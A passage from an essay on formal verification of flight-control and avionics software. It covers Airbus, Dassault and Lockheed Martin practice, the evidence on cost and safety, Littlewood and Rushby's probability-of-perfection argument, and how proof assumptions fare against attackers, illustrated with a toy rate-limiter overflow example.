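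Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, proposes a different solution for SPARK, which can compile its contracts into the program as checks. Testers run the integration tests with these checks on. If the compiler has mistranslated a function, its contract should very probably fail in one of the tests. The testers then run the same tests with the checks off and compare the outputs to make sure the checks did not affect them. AdaCore, which develops SPARK, discussed the procedure with the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA.

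The contracts determine how much this procedure can catch. If the compiler mistranslated the limiter's comparison `diff > 5` so that the surface moved up instead of down, a contract that only limits the step to 5 units would usually pass, because the step would still be 5 units. A contract with a separate case for each direction would fail on the first downward command.

In the same article, Moy wrote that no reasonable approach seemed able to show that a compiler preserves a program's meaning in every case. CompCert's theorem nearly shows this for C programs, and the authorities have since given credit for it. CompCert's project news for March 2026 reports that the compiler qualified for the new Multi-Function Computer of the ATR 42 and ATR 72, two turboprop airliners. AbsInt, which sells the compiler, did the qualification work with guidance from Airbus. No company had previously been able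 to claim credit under DO-178C, DO-333 and DO-330 for using a compiler on critical avionics software.

According to AbsInt's announcement, in Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), developers can use the credit as evidence of property preservation, even when the compiler optimises the code. Proofs on the source code can then replace certain tests of the executable against the low-level requirements, including robustness tests. AbsInt is describing its own product, but its claim covers only one step of verification. The announcement does not give the number of functions on the ATR computer that engineers have proved.

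### How Airbus persuaded the authorities

Airbus had to argue for most of its use of formal methods before DO-333 existed. DO-178B, in force from 1992, mentioned formal methods only as a possible alternative, and the applicant had to convince the authority that they were good enough. Developers complained to the standards bodies that there were no objective criteria for judging a project that used proofs. In *Formal Methods in Aerospace*, Wiels describes certification as a negotiation that continues throughout each aircraft's development. The parties start from the existing standards and can record special arrangements in a document called a Certification Review Item.

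Airbus and CEA reported their first trials of Caveat in 1999, and Airbus began using it for unit proof in 2002. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) describes the introduction of Caveat on one critical application of the A380. Only the design phase and the unit checks changed in the development cycle. This probably made the case easier for the authorities to judge, since they could compare one new activity with the unit tests it replaced.

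Airbus's argument to the authorities centred on completeness. Its engineers used proofs and reviews to show that their properties covered everything each function could do. Joyce, who saw the process from the drafting group, wrote that persuading the authorities was apparently "not a trivial matter", but they eventually agreed. Wiels, Delmas and colleagues confirm in *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (2012) that Airbus obtained certification credit for formal methods on the A380. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof replaced some of the testing for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport.

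For those parts, unit proof replaced testing each function with normal and abnormal inputs, except where the concern was run-time errors. This exception matters for security because a write outside an array is a run-time error that attackers commonly exploit. In 2009 Souyris and colleagues wrote that Airbus had so far dealt with run-time errors through coding rules, tests and reviews, and that Astrée now made it possible to prove that a whole program had none. In 2018 Brahmi and colleagues listed StackAnalyzer, aiT and a data-flow tool called Fan-C among the analysers that earned certification credit. They mentioned Astrée separately, as a tool that Airbus used before certification.

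This experience probably had a considerable influence on DO-333. Joyce's list of the drafting group includes two Airbus engineers, a Dassault engineer and officials from the FAA and EASA, and the rule that the set of requirements must be complete closely resembles the argument Airbus had already made. Moy wrote that five years after DO-333 was adopted, no avionics certification project had yet acknowledged using it, and attributed this to the lack of a general consensus on how to apply it. NASA had published worked examples by then, but stated that they did not represent a complete certification effort.

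### From selected parts to a standard process

By 2018 Airbus was extending unit proof from selected parts to whole products. In the new process, engineers write every contract in one formal language, and a configuration file records whether they will prove or test each function. They still have to test assembly code and any C code that the prover cannot handle, such as functions that work on linked lists. For those functions, a compiler turns the same contract into a test program that checks the results, and an engineer supplies the inputs. The proof tool checks that the contract covers all possible inputs, even for functions that engineers will test.

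DO-333 lets a company establish coverage for a software component by proof or by testing, but not by a mixture of the two, which its drafters concluded was impractical. Airbus therefore chooses one method for each function. A proved function needs no structural coverage, while a tested function must reach the coverage required for its design assurance level.

*Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2020) reports on the process after two years of use. Airbus had made it mandatory for all new avionics it develops in-house, and about 60 developers were using it on three products. These contained 3,315 C functions and 230 assembly routines. The engineers had proved 98.5 per cent of the C functions and tested the other 50 or so. They had to write loop invariants for 336 functions (about 10 per cent) and finish some proofs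 interactively for 75 (2.3 per cent).

These figures are impressive for industrial software, but the 98.5 per cent counts only C functions. With assembly routines included, the engineers had proved about 92 per cent of the total. In 2018, when the process was running on two medium-sized projects, Brahmi and colleagues had estimated that unit proof could verify about 90 per cent of the implementation, so the apparent rise since then may come largely from leaving out the assembly routines. Counting functions also gives a short function the same weight as a long one, and according to the 2020 presentation, developers sometimes split the software into too many pieces.

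The presentation also mentions that some developers wrote the code before the contract. A contract written afterwards can easily repeat what the code does, including its mistakes, and the proof will still succeed. Airbus planned stricter process checks and longer reviewer checklists to prevent this.

The authorities had accepted the plans for the three products, including those for software development and verification. Accepting plans is less than certifying the finished software, and Airbus intended to draw its full conclusions only once the first developments were complete. In 2018 the next candidates were two large redesigns, the Flight Warning Computer for the Airbus single-aisle family and the ATR Multi-Function Computer. CompCert's qualification for the ATR computer in 2026 is good evidence that an important part of the process has reached certification on at least one of them.

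### Dassault's robustness proofs

Since 2004, a group at Dassault Aviation has experimented with proofs of robustness for the flight control software of the company's Falcon business jets. A tool generates the C code from a graphical model, and the units that the group analyses average about 50,000 lines. The model contains a few hundred assertions that must hold for both normal and abnormal inputs. About 90 per cent of them are simple ranges, typically limits on the values that the program passes to library functions.

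The group uses two parts of Frama-C. Abstract interpretation proves about 85 per cent of the assertions and checks for run-time errors such as overflow. Deductive proof, using automatic provers, handles the rest. The engineers represent abnormal conditions by widening the input ranges, and their only other assumptions are those needed to model the computer's arithmetic.

If a wider range lets `cmd` reach 1,000, and `prev` is 298, the limiter returns 303, which exceeds its limit of 300. The proof fails until someone adds a line that restricts `cmd`. A Dassault proof therefore establishes much less than an Airbus contract about what a function computes, but it can depend less on the source of the inputs keeping them within an expected range, which is useful against attackers.

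Dassault used its own methods to meet the coverage objectives. Reviewers check that the set of assertions is complete, which is manageable because most of the assertions are simple. The engineers specify the data flows in the model and rely on a qualified code generator to add no others.

In practice, this work strengthened a human analysis, although Moy and Ledinot present it as a replacement for robustness testing. Dassault's engineers had justified internal assertions by hand because the company had found it costly and inconclusive to design tests that would show what happens when one breaks. Testers still checked what the control laws do, with pilots and real hardware in the loop. Moy and Ledinot describe the use as experimental and report no agreement with the authorities, such as Airbus had, to count it as certification evidence.

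### SPARK on the C-130J and later projects

Lockheed Martin used SPARK in 1997 for the control software of the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. According to Moy, BAE Systems has since used SPARK to prove critical properties of that software during maintenance. This is an important precedent because the software has been in service for decades and engineers have had to maintain its proofs as they changed it. But proving critical properties is narrower than proving a full contract for every function. Moy writes that Airbus replaced unit testing with proof but doesn't say this of the C-130J, so its tests may have continued alongside the proofs.

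It is harder to tell how much later projects have proved. Aerospace Innovations' *AdaCore Reports Growth in Memory-Safe Language Design Wins* carries a company announcement that significantly more American aerospace and defence programmes are choosing Ada, SPARK or Rust. But Ada and Rust programs can pass certification on tests alone, and a team can write in SPARK and prove only that its code has no run-time errors. So although more teams seem to have suitable tools, the announcement is weak evidence that they have proved what their software does.

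### What the proofs leave to testing

Verifying one function does not verify the whole aircraft. Suppose another function calls the limiter with its two arguments swapped, passing the command as `prev` and the surface's last position as `cmd`. With the surface at 0 and a command of 200, the limiter returns 195. This satisfies its contract, because 195 is within 5 units of 200, the value passed as `prev`. Both inputs were in range, so Astrée would raise no alarm. If the calling function's contract contains the same mistake, that function's proof also succeeds, and the software commands the surface to jump 195 units in a single cycle.

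A test of the whole program would expose this mistake quickly, and such tests remain a large part of the work. Airbus writes its high-level requirements in ordinary language and tests the integrated software against them. These tests also cover timing and properties that depend on the hardware. Souyris and colleagues wrote in 2009 that no cost-effective industrial technique could prove a whole avionics program correct against its requirements. AdaCore's *Summary of contributions to DO-178C/ED-12C objectives* likewise places the verification of high-level requirements outside the scope of the company's tools, including those for SPARK.

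Some tests would be necessary even if engineers could prove the whole program. Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain mandatory and to be the primary means of checking the executable. Engineers have to confirm that the software works with the actual computer, sensors and actuators, because a proof can only assume how they behave. Souyris and colleagues add that manufacturers often develop the hardware for a new aircraft's flight controls almost from scratch, and that large campaigns of software tests help to find its defects early. If proofs replace too many of those tests, engineers may find the hardware defects later.

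## What does the record show about the practical value of proof?

Advocates of formal verification claim that it finds errors that tests miss, saves money and makes flying safer. There is good evidence that it finds errors, though mostly in designs that engineers were still changing. The evidence that it saves money is patchier and comes largely from companies describing their own projects. Nobody has measured an effect on safety, and proofs about code would probably have prevented few of the best-known software-related failures of the past twenty years.

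### Errors that tests miss

Some of the most detailed error counts come from Rockwell Collins. Its engineers generate code from graphical models, and the company built a tool that translates those models into input for model checkers. Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* describes an early use on the FCS 5000, a flight control system for business and regional jets. The part studied, which decides which flight modes are armed or active, had 36 modes and 488 transitions between them. Engineers found 26 errors in an early version, 17 of them with the model checker. The product's engineers judged that tests and inspections could have missed 13 of those 17 and would probably have missed another.

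A larger application was the Window Manager of the ADGS-2100, a cockpit display system. It controls which information appears on which screen and reroutes the most critical data after a component failure. In *Software Model Checking Takes Off*, Miller, Whalen and Cofer (2010) report that its largest component had 1.5 × 10³⁷ reachable states. The engineers checked 563 properties and corrected 98 errors, and by the end of the project the developers were rerunning the checks after every design change. But these errors were in early versions of the design, and later tests would have caught some unknown number of them.

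A fairer comparison needs two teams working on the same software. The US Air Force paid for such a trial on a flight control program that Lockheed Martin had written for an unmanned aircraft. The trial covered the redundancy manager, which compares three copies of each sensor and excludes any that has failed. A Lockheed Martin team wrote tests from the requirements, while a Rockwell Collins team turned the same requirements into 62 properties and checked them with the model checker NuSMV. According to Miller, the teams communicated only through one Lockheed Martin engineer, so that neither would influence the other. The model-checking team found 12 errors, and the testing team found none.

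Whalen, Cofer and colleagues (2008), in *Integration of Formal Analysis into a Model-Based Software Development Process*, explain one of the errors. The requirements did not allow the software to declare a sensor failed because it had disagreed with the other two for a single frame, or cycle. For sensor B, the team wrote this as

AG (¬miscompare_B → AX ¬failed_B)

AG means "in every reachable state" and AX means "in every possible next state". If B agrees with the others now, the software must not declare it failed in the next frame, because B can have disagreed for one frame at most. The design violated this rule because all three sensors shared one counter of consecutive disagreements. With a limit of five, for example, sensor A could disagree for four frames and recover in the fifth, just as B disagreed for the first time. The counter would reach five and the software would declare B failed.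 A tester would have found this only by making one sensor recover in the same frame that another began to disagree, with the counter one short of its limit. Giving each sensor its own counter corrected the error.

The twelve-to-nil result still overstates the advantage of model checking, because the testers had not run a comprehensive test programme. *Toward Practical Formal Analysis of Flight Control Systems* (Storm, 2009), which gives Lockheed Martin's own assessment, estimates what such a programme would have found.

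| Lockheed Martin's classification | Errors | Full testing would probably have found |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Severity 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Led to a change in the requirements | 2 | no estimate |
| Redundant | 1 | no estimate |
| Requirement not yet implemented | 3 | no estimate |

None of the twelve errors was of severity 1 or 2, the only levels that can affect the safety of flight. Storm estimates that model checking found three genuine errors of moderate severity that even thorough testing would probably have missed. That is still useful for a component whose model has only 169 blocks, especially since the program contains a copy of the component for each of ten control surfaces.

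Model checking also took less time than testing. Storm puts testing at 60 per cent of the combined effort and model checking at 40 per cent. Cofer, Whalen and Miller likewise write that model checking took one-third less time. (Miller and colleagues write that the testers spent "almost half as much" time as the model checkers, but this is probably a misprint, since Miller later wrote "almost half again as much".) The model-checking hours include diagnosing and repairing the design, while the testing hours include only writing, running and correcting the tests, so the real advantage of model checking may have been larger.

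However, the comparison covers only recurring work and leaves out the time spent extending the translator to handle Lockheed Martin's models. Whalen and colleagues report 399.8 hours for the whole model-checking effort, of which about 130 were recurring. If those 130 hours are Storm's 40 per cent, testing took about 195 hours, and model checking, including the tool work, took about twice as long. A company would need further projects to recover the extra time, and an early result suggested that it could. When Lockheed Martin supplied a modified design with ten more requirements, the team needed about eight hours to adapt the model, check it and trace six violations to a single logic error.

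These successes all involve software whose variables are mostly yes/no values or short lists of options. In the second phase of the Air Force project, the same group examined the part of a similar program that calculates commands for six control surfaces. This part uses floating-point numbers, which the model checker could not handle, so the engineers converted them to integers and lost some precision. They found five errors, but the conversion made the analysis unsound, so finding no further violations did not guarantee that the original design had none.

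### What proof costs and saves

Verification is so expensive that even a modest saving matters. Brahmi and colleagues put it at about 70 per cent of the development cost of Airbus's avionics software in 2018, and the share was still growing. Errors also cost more to correct the later engineers find them. Storm estimates that correcting an error found in testing costs 15 times as much as correcting one found during design. Storm also estimates that an hour of integrated system testing costs about $1,259, including the test rig, flight hardware, building, staff and electricity.

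In the Lockheed Martin trial, the team found eight errors in about 130 recurring hours, or roughly 16 hours each, excluding the redundant error and the three from unimplemented requirements. At Storm's figure of $200 an hour for a test engineer, finding each error cost about $3,250, less than three hours of system testing. This rough estimate leaves out the tool work, but it suggests that early detection could pay for itself even if tests would eventually have found the same errors.

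The time a first proof takes is a poor guide to how long later ones will take. In 1993 and 1994 Rockwell Collins and the research institute SRI International proved the microcode, the lowest level of program inside a processor, for 11 instructions of an avionics chip. Miller reports that this took 308 hours per instruction. A second chip took about 38 hours for each of 57 instructions. Miller attributes the drop to reused libraries and proof strategies, designers who had learned to write the specifications themselves, and a simpler chip designed to be verifiable. The drop is probably smaller than it looks, because the 308-hour figure includes the time spent specifying 108 instructions, divided by only the 11 that the team proved. The proofs alone took about 73 hours per instruction.

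Moy and Ledinot give a rare estimate of the work saved by using proof repeatedly on flight control software. They estimate that at Dassault, checking the design rules and justifying the robustness assertions by hand takes about a person-month for every release. Setting up the automated analysis takes about as long, so there is no gain on a single release. For later releases, the engineers who verify the model can rerun the analysis themselves, which saves roughly a person-month each time. Over ten releases the net saving would be about nine person-months, less whatever time the engineers spend on updates. The proof expert may also have to revisit some of the assertions after a substantial change to the algorithms. The saving is small next to the cost of a flight control system, and because it comes from replacing human analysis, it doesn't show what Dassault would save by replacing tests.

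Airbus intended its new process to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 per cent. Brahmi and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it had not yet reached this target and that they had no definite productivity measurements, but they were "very confident" of a 50 per cent productivity gain in those phases on the first two projects. It is unclear whether this means that engineers produce half as much again per hour, which would cut the cost by a third, or that the cost halves. Either saving would be well short of 75 per cent.

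Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues' main evidence was the degree of automation. In a small driver component, tools generated 78 per cent of the design, code and verification data, and people wrote the rest. That figure doesn't measure working hours, and people still wrote the parts that need the most thought, such as the contracts and the code. The team reported that after two years of use, developments were on schedule and Airbus was seeing the benefits it had expected. They gave no cost figure, but they mentioned that each developer takes 12 days of training before starting, which any estimate of savings should include.

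The actual result against the 75 per cent target is therefore unknown. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) notes that Airbus has released no financial estimates, but cites industry surveys for typical savings of 30 to 50 per cent. It credits this range partly to Moy and Ledinot, whose article contains no such figure. Moy and Ledinot do report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing at Airbus, in particular because it makes maintenance easier. This is credible, since engineers can rerun a proof automatically after a change, but one of the article's authors works for Airbus, and the article gives no numbers for the comparison.

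Smaller companies may find it harder to recover the initial cost. *An experimental Study using ACSL and Frama-C* (Dordowsky, 2015) describes a trial at ESG, a medium-sized company in Munich, whose engineers wrote a formal specification for one function from a real avionics project and verified part of the code. Dordowsky questioned whether a company with limited resources could make deductive proof part of its normal development. Airbus could spread the cost of its own languages, compilers and training over many products, but a company of ESG's size cannot.

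### Would a proof have prevented the failures?

Safety depends more on which errors reach an aircraft in service than on how many errors engineers find during development. Six well-known cases show what a proof about the code could and could not have caught.

The clearest candidate is a counter in the Boeing 787. In 2015 the FAA ordered airlines to switch off the aircraft's electrical power at regular intervals, because a counter in each generator control unit overflowed after 248 days of continuous power. The unit then went into a fail-safe mode. If the four main units had started together, they would all do this at once and the aircraft would lose all its alternating current, possibly in flight. The number of days fits a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second:

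2³¹ / (100 × 86,400) ≈ 248.6 days

Analysers such as Astrée look for overflows, but the result would depend on how long the engineers assumed the unit would run. If they assumed ten hours between restarts, the counter would reach only 3.6 million, below its limit of about 2.1 billion, and the analyser would correctly raise no alarm. It would find the problem only if the engineers allowed for an aircraft that stays powered for months.

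In 2005, a Boeing 777 climbing out of Perth pitched up because of a fault in logic much like that of the redundancy manager in the Lockheed Martin trial. Its inertial reference unit was using false accelerations. The ATSB found that one accelerometer had failed in 2001 and that the unit had excluded it. When a second one failed during the flight, a software anomaly allowed the unit to use data from the first again. The property that the unit never uses a sensor it has identified as faulty is easy to state and well suited to model checking. A proof might well have prevented this incident if the engineers had thought to include a restart and a second failure in the model.

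The fault behind the 2008 Qantas A330 upset lay in the algorithm itself, so only a proof of a broader safety property would have revealed it.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The aircraft's MCAS function moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the angle of attack was too high. In both accidents, a false reading activated it repeatedly. The Indonesian investigators' final report on the first crash listed the reliance on one sensor and mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond among the contributing factors. Boeing's safety assessment had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic. The software did what its requirements called for, so a proof against them would have succeeded. An attempt to prove that no single faulty sensor could repeatedly push the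 nose down would have failed immediately, but an engineer who asked whether one could do so could have found the answer by reading the design.

An Airbus A400M transport aircraft crashed near Seville on its first flight in May 2015, killing four of the six people on board. Airbus told operators that three of the four engines had stopped responding normally to the power levers after take-off. When the crew reduced the power to idle, those engines stayed there. Reuters reported that someone had accidentally erased the calibration data for the three engines' torque sensors while installing software. A proof of the engine software would probably have assumed that this data was present, and that assumption would have been false on this flight. Formal methods might still have helped earlier, because engineers who have to specify an output for every input condition must decide what an engine should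 do in flight when its calibration data is missing.

An ordinary proof could not have ruled out the corrupted data that led to the A320 recall of 2025. But the fix for most of the affected aircraft was to return to an earlier version of the software, which suggests that the newer version handled corrupted data less well. Engineers could in principle prove that no single flipped bit causes a dangerous elevator movement, but only if their model includes such flips.

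Moy and Ledinot write that errors in fielded systems tend to lie in the requirements rather than the code, though they give no data. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, says wrong requirements appear to be the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems, and cites five reports on aircraft incidents and accidents, including an interim one on the Qantas upset and one on the 777. The six cases only partly fit this pattern. Only the 787 counter is plainly a coding error of the kind an automatic analyser looks for, though the 777 is arguable. The Qantas and 737 MAX cases fit the claim about requirements well. At Seville and in the A320 recall, the immediate trouble was missing or corrupted data, and the requirements were at fault only in that they could have demanded a safer response.

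Six famous cases are not a random sample, and dramatic incidents may differ from the many minor faults that airlines report. Still, there is good reason to expect few coding errors among them. Much of DO-178C, like its predecessor, consists of checking code against requirements, so the errors that survive are likely to be ones these checks cannot detect. Unit proof strengthens a part of the process that already worked well. Proving system-level properties of a design has more potential to prevent accidents, and two of the twelve errors in the Lockheed Martin trial led to changes in the requirements.

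### Why nobody has measured the effect on safety

Accident statistics are unlikely to show whether proof reduces accidents. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that no one had attributed a death to faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. That count of zero covers software with and without proofs, so software with proofs could not have done better. The 737 MAX deaths do not change the count, since the implementation followed the requirements.

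There is also no control group, because no manufacturer has flown two fleets of the same aircraft for decades, one with proofs and one without. The Airbus models with unit proof differ from older models in their hardware, their engineers' experience and much else, and they also went through extensive testing.

Even a record with no failures would be weak evidence that the failure rate is extremely low. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3. Flying 28 million hours without a failure therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about one in 9 million hours. That limit is roughly a hundred times too high to confirm a rate of one in a billion. Two fleets with true rates of one in a billion and one in a hundred million hours would probably both fly 28 million hours without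 a failure.

Butler and Finelli calculated that testing before the aircraft enters service cannot fill the gap. According to Rushby, random tests that match real operating conditions can measure failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴. Engineers once hoped to get round this limit by having several independently written versions of a program vote. If three versions each fail with probability 10⁻³ and their failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 10⁻⁹. But experiments showed that independently written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Engineers would therefore have to measure how often the versions fail together, which is as infeasible as measuring the original rate.

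### The probability that software is perfect

One way around the problem is to estimate p, the probability that the software is free of faults. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini used p to explain current certification practice. Bev Littlewood first proposed the idea, and Rushby developed it with him. They call software perfect if it will never fail. This is a stronger condition than correctness, because a program that meets its requirements can still fail if those requirements are wrong.

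For a single use of the program, known as a demand, the probability of failure is (1 − p) × q, where q is the probability that an imperfect program fails. If the assessor makes the very cautious assumption that an imperfect program always fails, q is 1 and

P(fails) ≤ 1 − p

Estimating the chance that a program has any fault at all connects evidence about correctness, such as a proof, to the failure probabilities that aircraft safety assessments use. For a single program, this estimate is not enough, because few assessors would accept that the chance is below one in a billion.

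The idea becomes more useful in a system with two channels, one complex and one simple. The complex channel does the main work, such as managing the fuel, while the simple one, the monitor, checks for dangerous behaviour and starts a recovery. The system fails to act safely only if both channels fail on the same demand. Assessors cannot multiply the two failure probabilities, because a demand that causes one channel to fail may well cause the other to fail too. But they can multiply the probability that the complex channel fails by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, because whether the monitor is perfect does not depend on which demand arrives, and a perfect monitor handles the difficult demands too.

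Rushby gives an example. Suppose an assessor can justify a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ for the main channel, which is about the limit of what testing can measure, and a 10⁻⁴ chance that the formally verified monitor is imperfect. The probability that both fail is then at most

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

per demand. Rushby would allow about 10⁻⁵ of the monitor's 10⁻⁴ for a flaw in the proof tool and divide the rest between errors in the formal specification and gaps in what the proofs cover. Specification errors worried him most, since a sound and complete proof "may not mean what we think it means". He knew of no case in which a false result from a major proof tool had gone on to be used in a larger project.

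A probability of 10⁻⁸ is far better than testing alone can support, though still ten times too high if the target is 10⁻⁹ per demand. It also depends on the two channels having no common weakness. Suppose the assessor sees one chance in a million that a single mistake, such as a shared misunderstanding of how the aircraft behaves, has made both channels useless. The total becomes

10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁸ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁶

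which is about a hundred times worse, and almost all of it comes from the shared mistake. A better proof of the monitor would hardly change the result. Littlewood and Rushby's method lets the assessor include such a term, but the assessor has to choose its size.

The 10⁻⁴ for the monitor is also a judgement. One interpretation is that, of ten thousand comparable programs developed with equal care to solve the same problem, one would contain a fault. No one has such a collection, so the number expresses the assessor's confidence. Rushby acknowledges this and argues that sufficiently thorough attempts to find mistakes in the specification could justify the figure.

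The more serious limitation is that Rushby leaves wrong requirements out of the calculation. He reasons that a monitor's requirements come directly from the safety case, the argument that the whole aircraft is acceptably safe, so an error in them would undermine the aircraft's certification and not just the software. This division of responsibility is reasonable, but it means the calculation excludes the kind of failure Rushby considers dominant. A monitor built on the assumptions behind the 737 MAX could have scored well.

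## What changes when the fault is chosen by an attacker?

Proofs about flight software share a common form. The engineers fix a set E of environments, meaning all the combinations of inputs, hardware behaviour and surroundings that their assumptions allow. They then prove that

for every e in E, the system running in e satisfies P

where P is the specification. For the rate limiter, E covers every case in which both inputs lie between −300 and 300 and the hardware computes correctly, and P is the contract.

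This statement contains no probabilities, so within E the guarantee does not depend on how often an environment occurs or who caused it. This is the strongest argument that guarantees built for accidents also hold against attacks. Test results carry over less well, because an attacker can look for inputs the testers left out. The *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016), from a meeting of the US National Science Foundation, calls formal methods indispensable to security and argues that without rigorous modelling, realistic systems "will always offer behaviors an adversary can exploit".

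The proof guarantees P only in environments in E. If P fails in some environment, that environment is outside E, so a successful attack on a proved system has to break an assumption. In *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, Jaeger and Hardin recommend looking for an assumption to break as a heuristic for attacking such a system.

A claim of security needs an attacker model, which lists what the engineers assume an adversary can see, change and send. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, point out that "secure" can mean that a system withstands the attacks people actually make on it, all possible attacks, or all attacks by someone with specified powers. A proof can establish only that a system is secure against an attacker with specified powers, but non-experts tend to think "secure" means it withstands all possible attacks.

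### Breaking the rate limiter

Suppose the limiter runs on a processor whose integers have 16 bits, so they range from −32,768 to 32,767 and wrap round when they overflow. The surface is at its lower limit, and the limiter receives

prev = −300, cmd = 32767

The true difference is 33,067, which does not fit, so the processor stores 33,067 − 65,536 = −32,469. This is less than −5, so the program takes the branch for downward movement and returns −305. The command was for the largest possible upward movement, but the surface moves down past its limit.

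In the next cycle `prev` is −305, and the same command takes the surface to −310. If the software runs 100 cycles a second and each unit is a tenth of a degree, the output would be 10 degrees beyond the limit after a fifth of a second. An attacker who knows which side of zero the surface is on can always drive it further out by sending a large positive command when it is below zero and a large negative one when it is above.

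While `prev` is in its normal range, the program still meets the part of its contract that limits the output to a change of at most 5 units per cycle, whatever 16-bit value arrives as `cmd`. But if the attacker keeps sending 32,767 for 6,493 cycles (about 65 seconds), `prev` reaches −32,765. The difference then wraps to −4, the program takes the third branch, and the output jumps to 32,767 in a single cycle.

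The proof correctly ruled out overflow, but only for inputs in the assumed range. A broken sensor could also send 32,767, but it would have to do so while the surface was in the wrong position, whereas an attacker can wait for that position.

### Who guarantees the input?

Jaeger and Hardin contrast preconditions with guards, which are checks inside the program. If a caller violates a precondition, anything may happen. In their example, a function returns the first element of a list, and its specification covers only non-empty lists. A malicious programmer can make the function return a secret value for an empty list, and the proof of correctness still succeeds.

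The limiter needs only a short guard:

```c
if (cmd > 300)  cmd = 300;
if (cmd < -300) cmd = -300;
```

The proof now covers all 65,536 values of `cmd`, so the engineers can drop their assumption about it. This takes only a few instructions per cycle and is well worth doing.

However, the guard checks only the size of the command. If the pilot's controls send −300 and an attacker replaces it with 300, the surface moves up by 5 units per cycle, as the contract allows. The surface needs to follow the pilot's controls, and a function that receives only two numbers cannot establish that it does.

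The engineers have to look at where the value of `cmd` comes from. Astrée's check on its range is valid only if nothing but the analysed code can supply that value. If `cmd` arrives in a message from another computer, analysing that computer's program guarantees nothing about a forged message. Some radio signals that aircraft use carry no authentication, so the receiver cannot tell who sent them.

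With authentication, the sender computes a code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks it. The engineers then have to assume that nobody else has the key, instead of assuming that nobody else can send messages. *Using Rely/Guarantee to Pinpoint Assumptions underlying Security Protocols* (2023) lists the secrecy of keys among the typical assumptions of security protocols. The paper adapts a technique for programs that share variables, in which designers write down the interference that each component relies on others not to cause. It argues that designers can assume less about attackers by adding checks that run during operation. The guard and the authentication code are both such checks, and each replaces an assumption with one that is easier to defend, although some assumption always remains.

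### Redundant channels

Suppose an aircraft has three independent channels, each of which fails on one flight in 10,000, and follows any two that agree. The vote can go wrong only if at least two channels fail on the same flight. With p = 10⁻⁴, the probability is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸

or about 3 flights in 100 million. This is more than 3,000 times better than a single channel.

The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. If all three run the unguarded limiter and an attacker sends the forged command to each of them, they all return −305 and the vote is unanimous. The system then fails on any flight the attacker chooses. Veríssimo, Neves and colleagues (2004), in *Intrusion-Tolerant Middleware*, give this loss of independence as a main reason why methods for accidental faults do not transfer directly to malicious ones. They add that errors normally spread after an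 intrusion, since an attacker can use one compromised component to reach the next.

Using different software in each channel helps against an attacker, but less than it does against accidents. Engineers multiply the small probabilities of independent accidental failures, whereas the work an attacker must do for each version roughly adds up. If finding a usable flaw in one version takes six months, finding one in a second version may take another six, and the attacker can hold back the first flaw until the second is ready. Defeating two channels then takes about twice as much work as defeating one. Disabling a computer could take less work than that. An Airbus flight control computer shuts off its outputs when its command and monitoring channels disagree, so in principle a flaw in either channel could be enough.

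Unlike voting, a proof can show that no input in E triggers the shared flaw. But identical channels also rely on the same proof assumptions, so adding more channels gives no protection when an attacker breaks one of those assumptions.

### How likely are the assumptions to hold?

David Powell, a French researcher on fault tolerance, introduced the idea of assumption coverage in 1992. It is the probability that an assumption holds in the real system. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, relates it to dependability with the formula

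Pr(P) = Pr(P given X) × Pr(X) + ε

X stands for the assumptions, and ε for the cases in which the system satisfies P by luck even though X is false. A correct proof makes the first factor equal to 1. A cautious assessor ignores ε, so the result is at most Pr(X). If the limiter's range assumption fails once in 10 million flight hours, a correct proof supports a claim of about one failure in 10 million hours, and a better proof tool would not change this.

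Weaker assumptions have higher coverage but usually require more equipment. Powell compares systems built to survive the failure of one unit. Two units are enough if a failed unit stops, but four are needed if it can send anything, including different values to different units. In Powell's example, each unit fails on average once in five years and a mission lasts ten hours, so a given unit has about a 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ chance of failing during a mission. The approximate chance that the whole system fails is as follows.

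| Share of unit failures that are clean stops | Two units | Four units |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 99 per cent | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

If every failure is a clean stop, the smaller system is better because it has fewer units that can fail. But if only 1 per cent of failures are of another kind, the smaller system is about 15 times worse than the larger one.

For accidental faults, engineers can estimate that 1 per cent from experiments and service records. An attacker who has taken over a unit has little reason to let it stop cleanly, so the figure could be close to 100 per cent. In *Intrusion-Resilient Middleware Design and Validation*, Verissimo, Correia and colleagues therefore advise against restrictive assumptions about malicious faults unless a component's construction enforces them. They typically use 3f + 1 copies of a service to tolerate f compromised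 ones. A flaw shared by the copies would let an attacker compromise more than f, so they also recommend making the copies different and regularly restoring them with random changes, which make what the attacker has learned out of date.

Freiling and Armknecht's *Attacker Models and Assumption Coverage* explains why Pr(X) is so hard to quantify when there is an attacker. In safety engineering, the assumptions about faults are usually fixed for a given situation, and engineers can often measure them. The protection they choose doesn't affect the faults either. For example, cosmic rays don't become more frequent because a computer corrects flipped bits. In security, an expert chooses the assumptions and has to keep checking them, because they can become false without warning. Defences also change what attackers do. Attackers may go round a defence if it is weak, or choose another target if it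 is strong.

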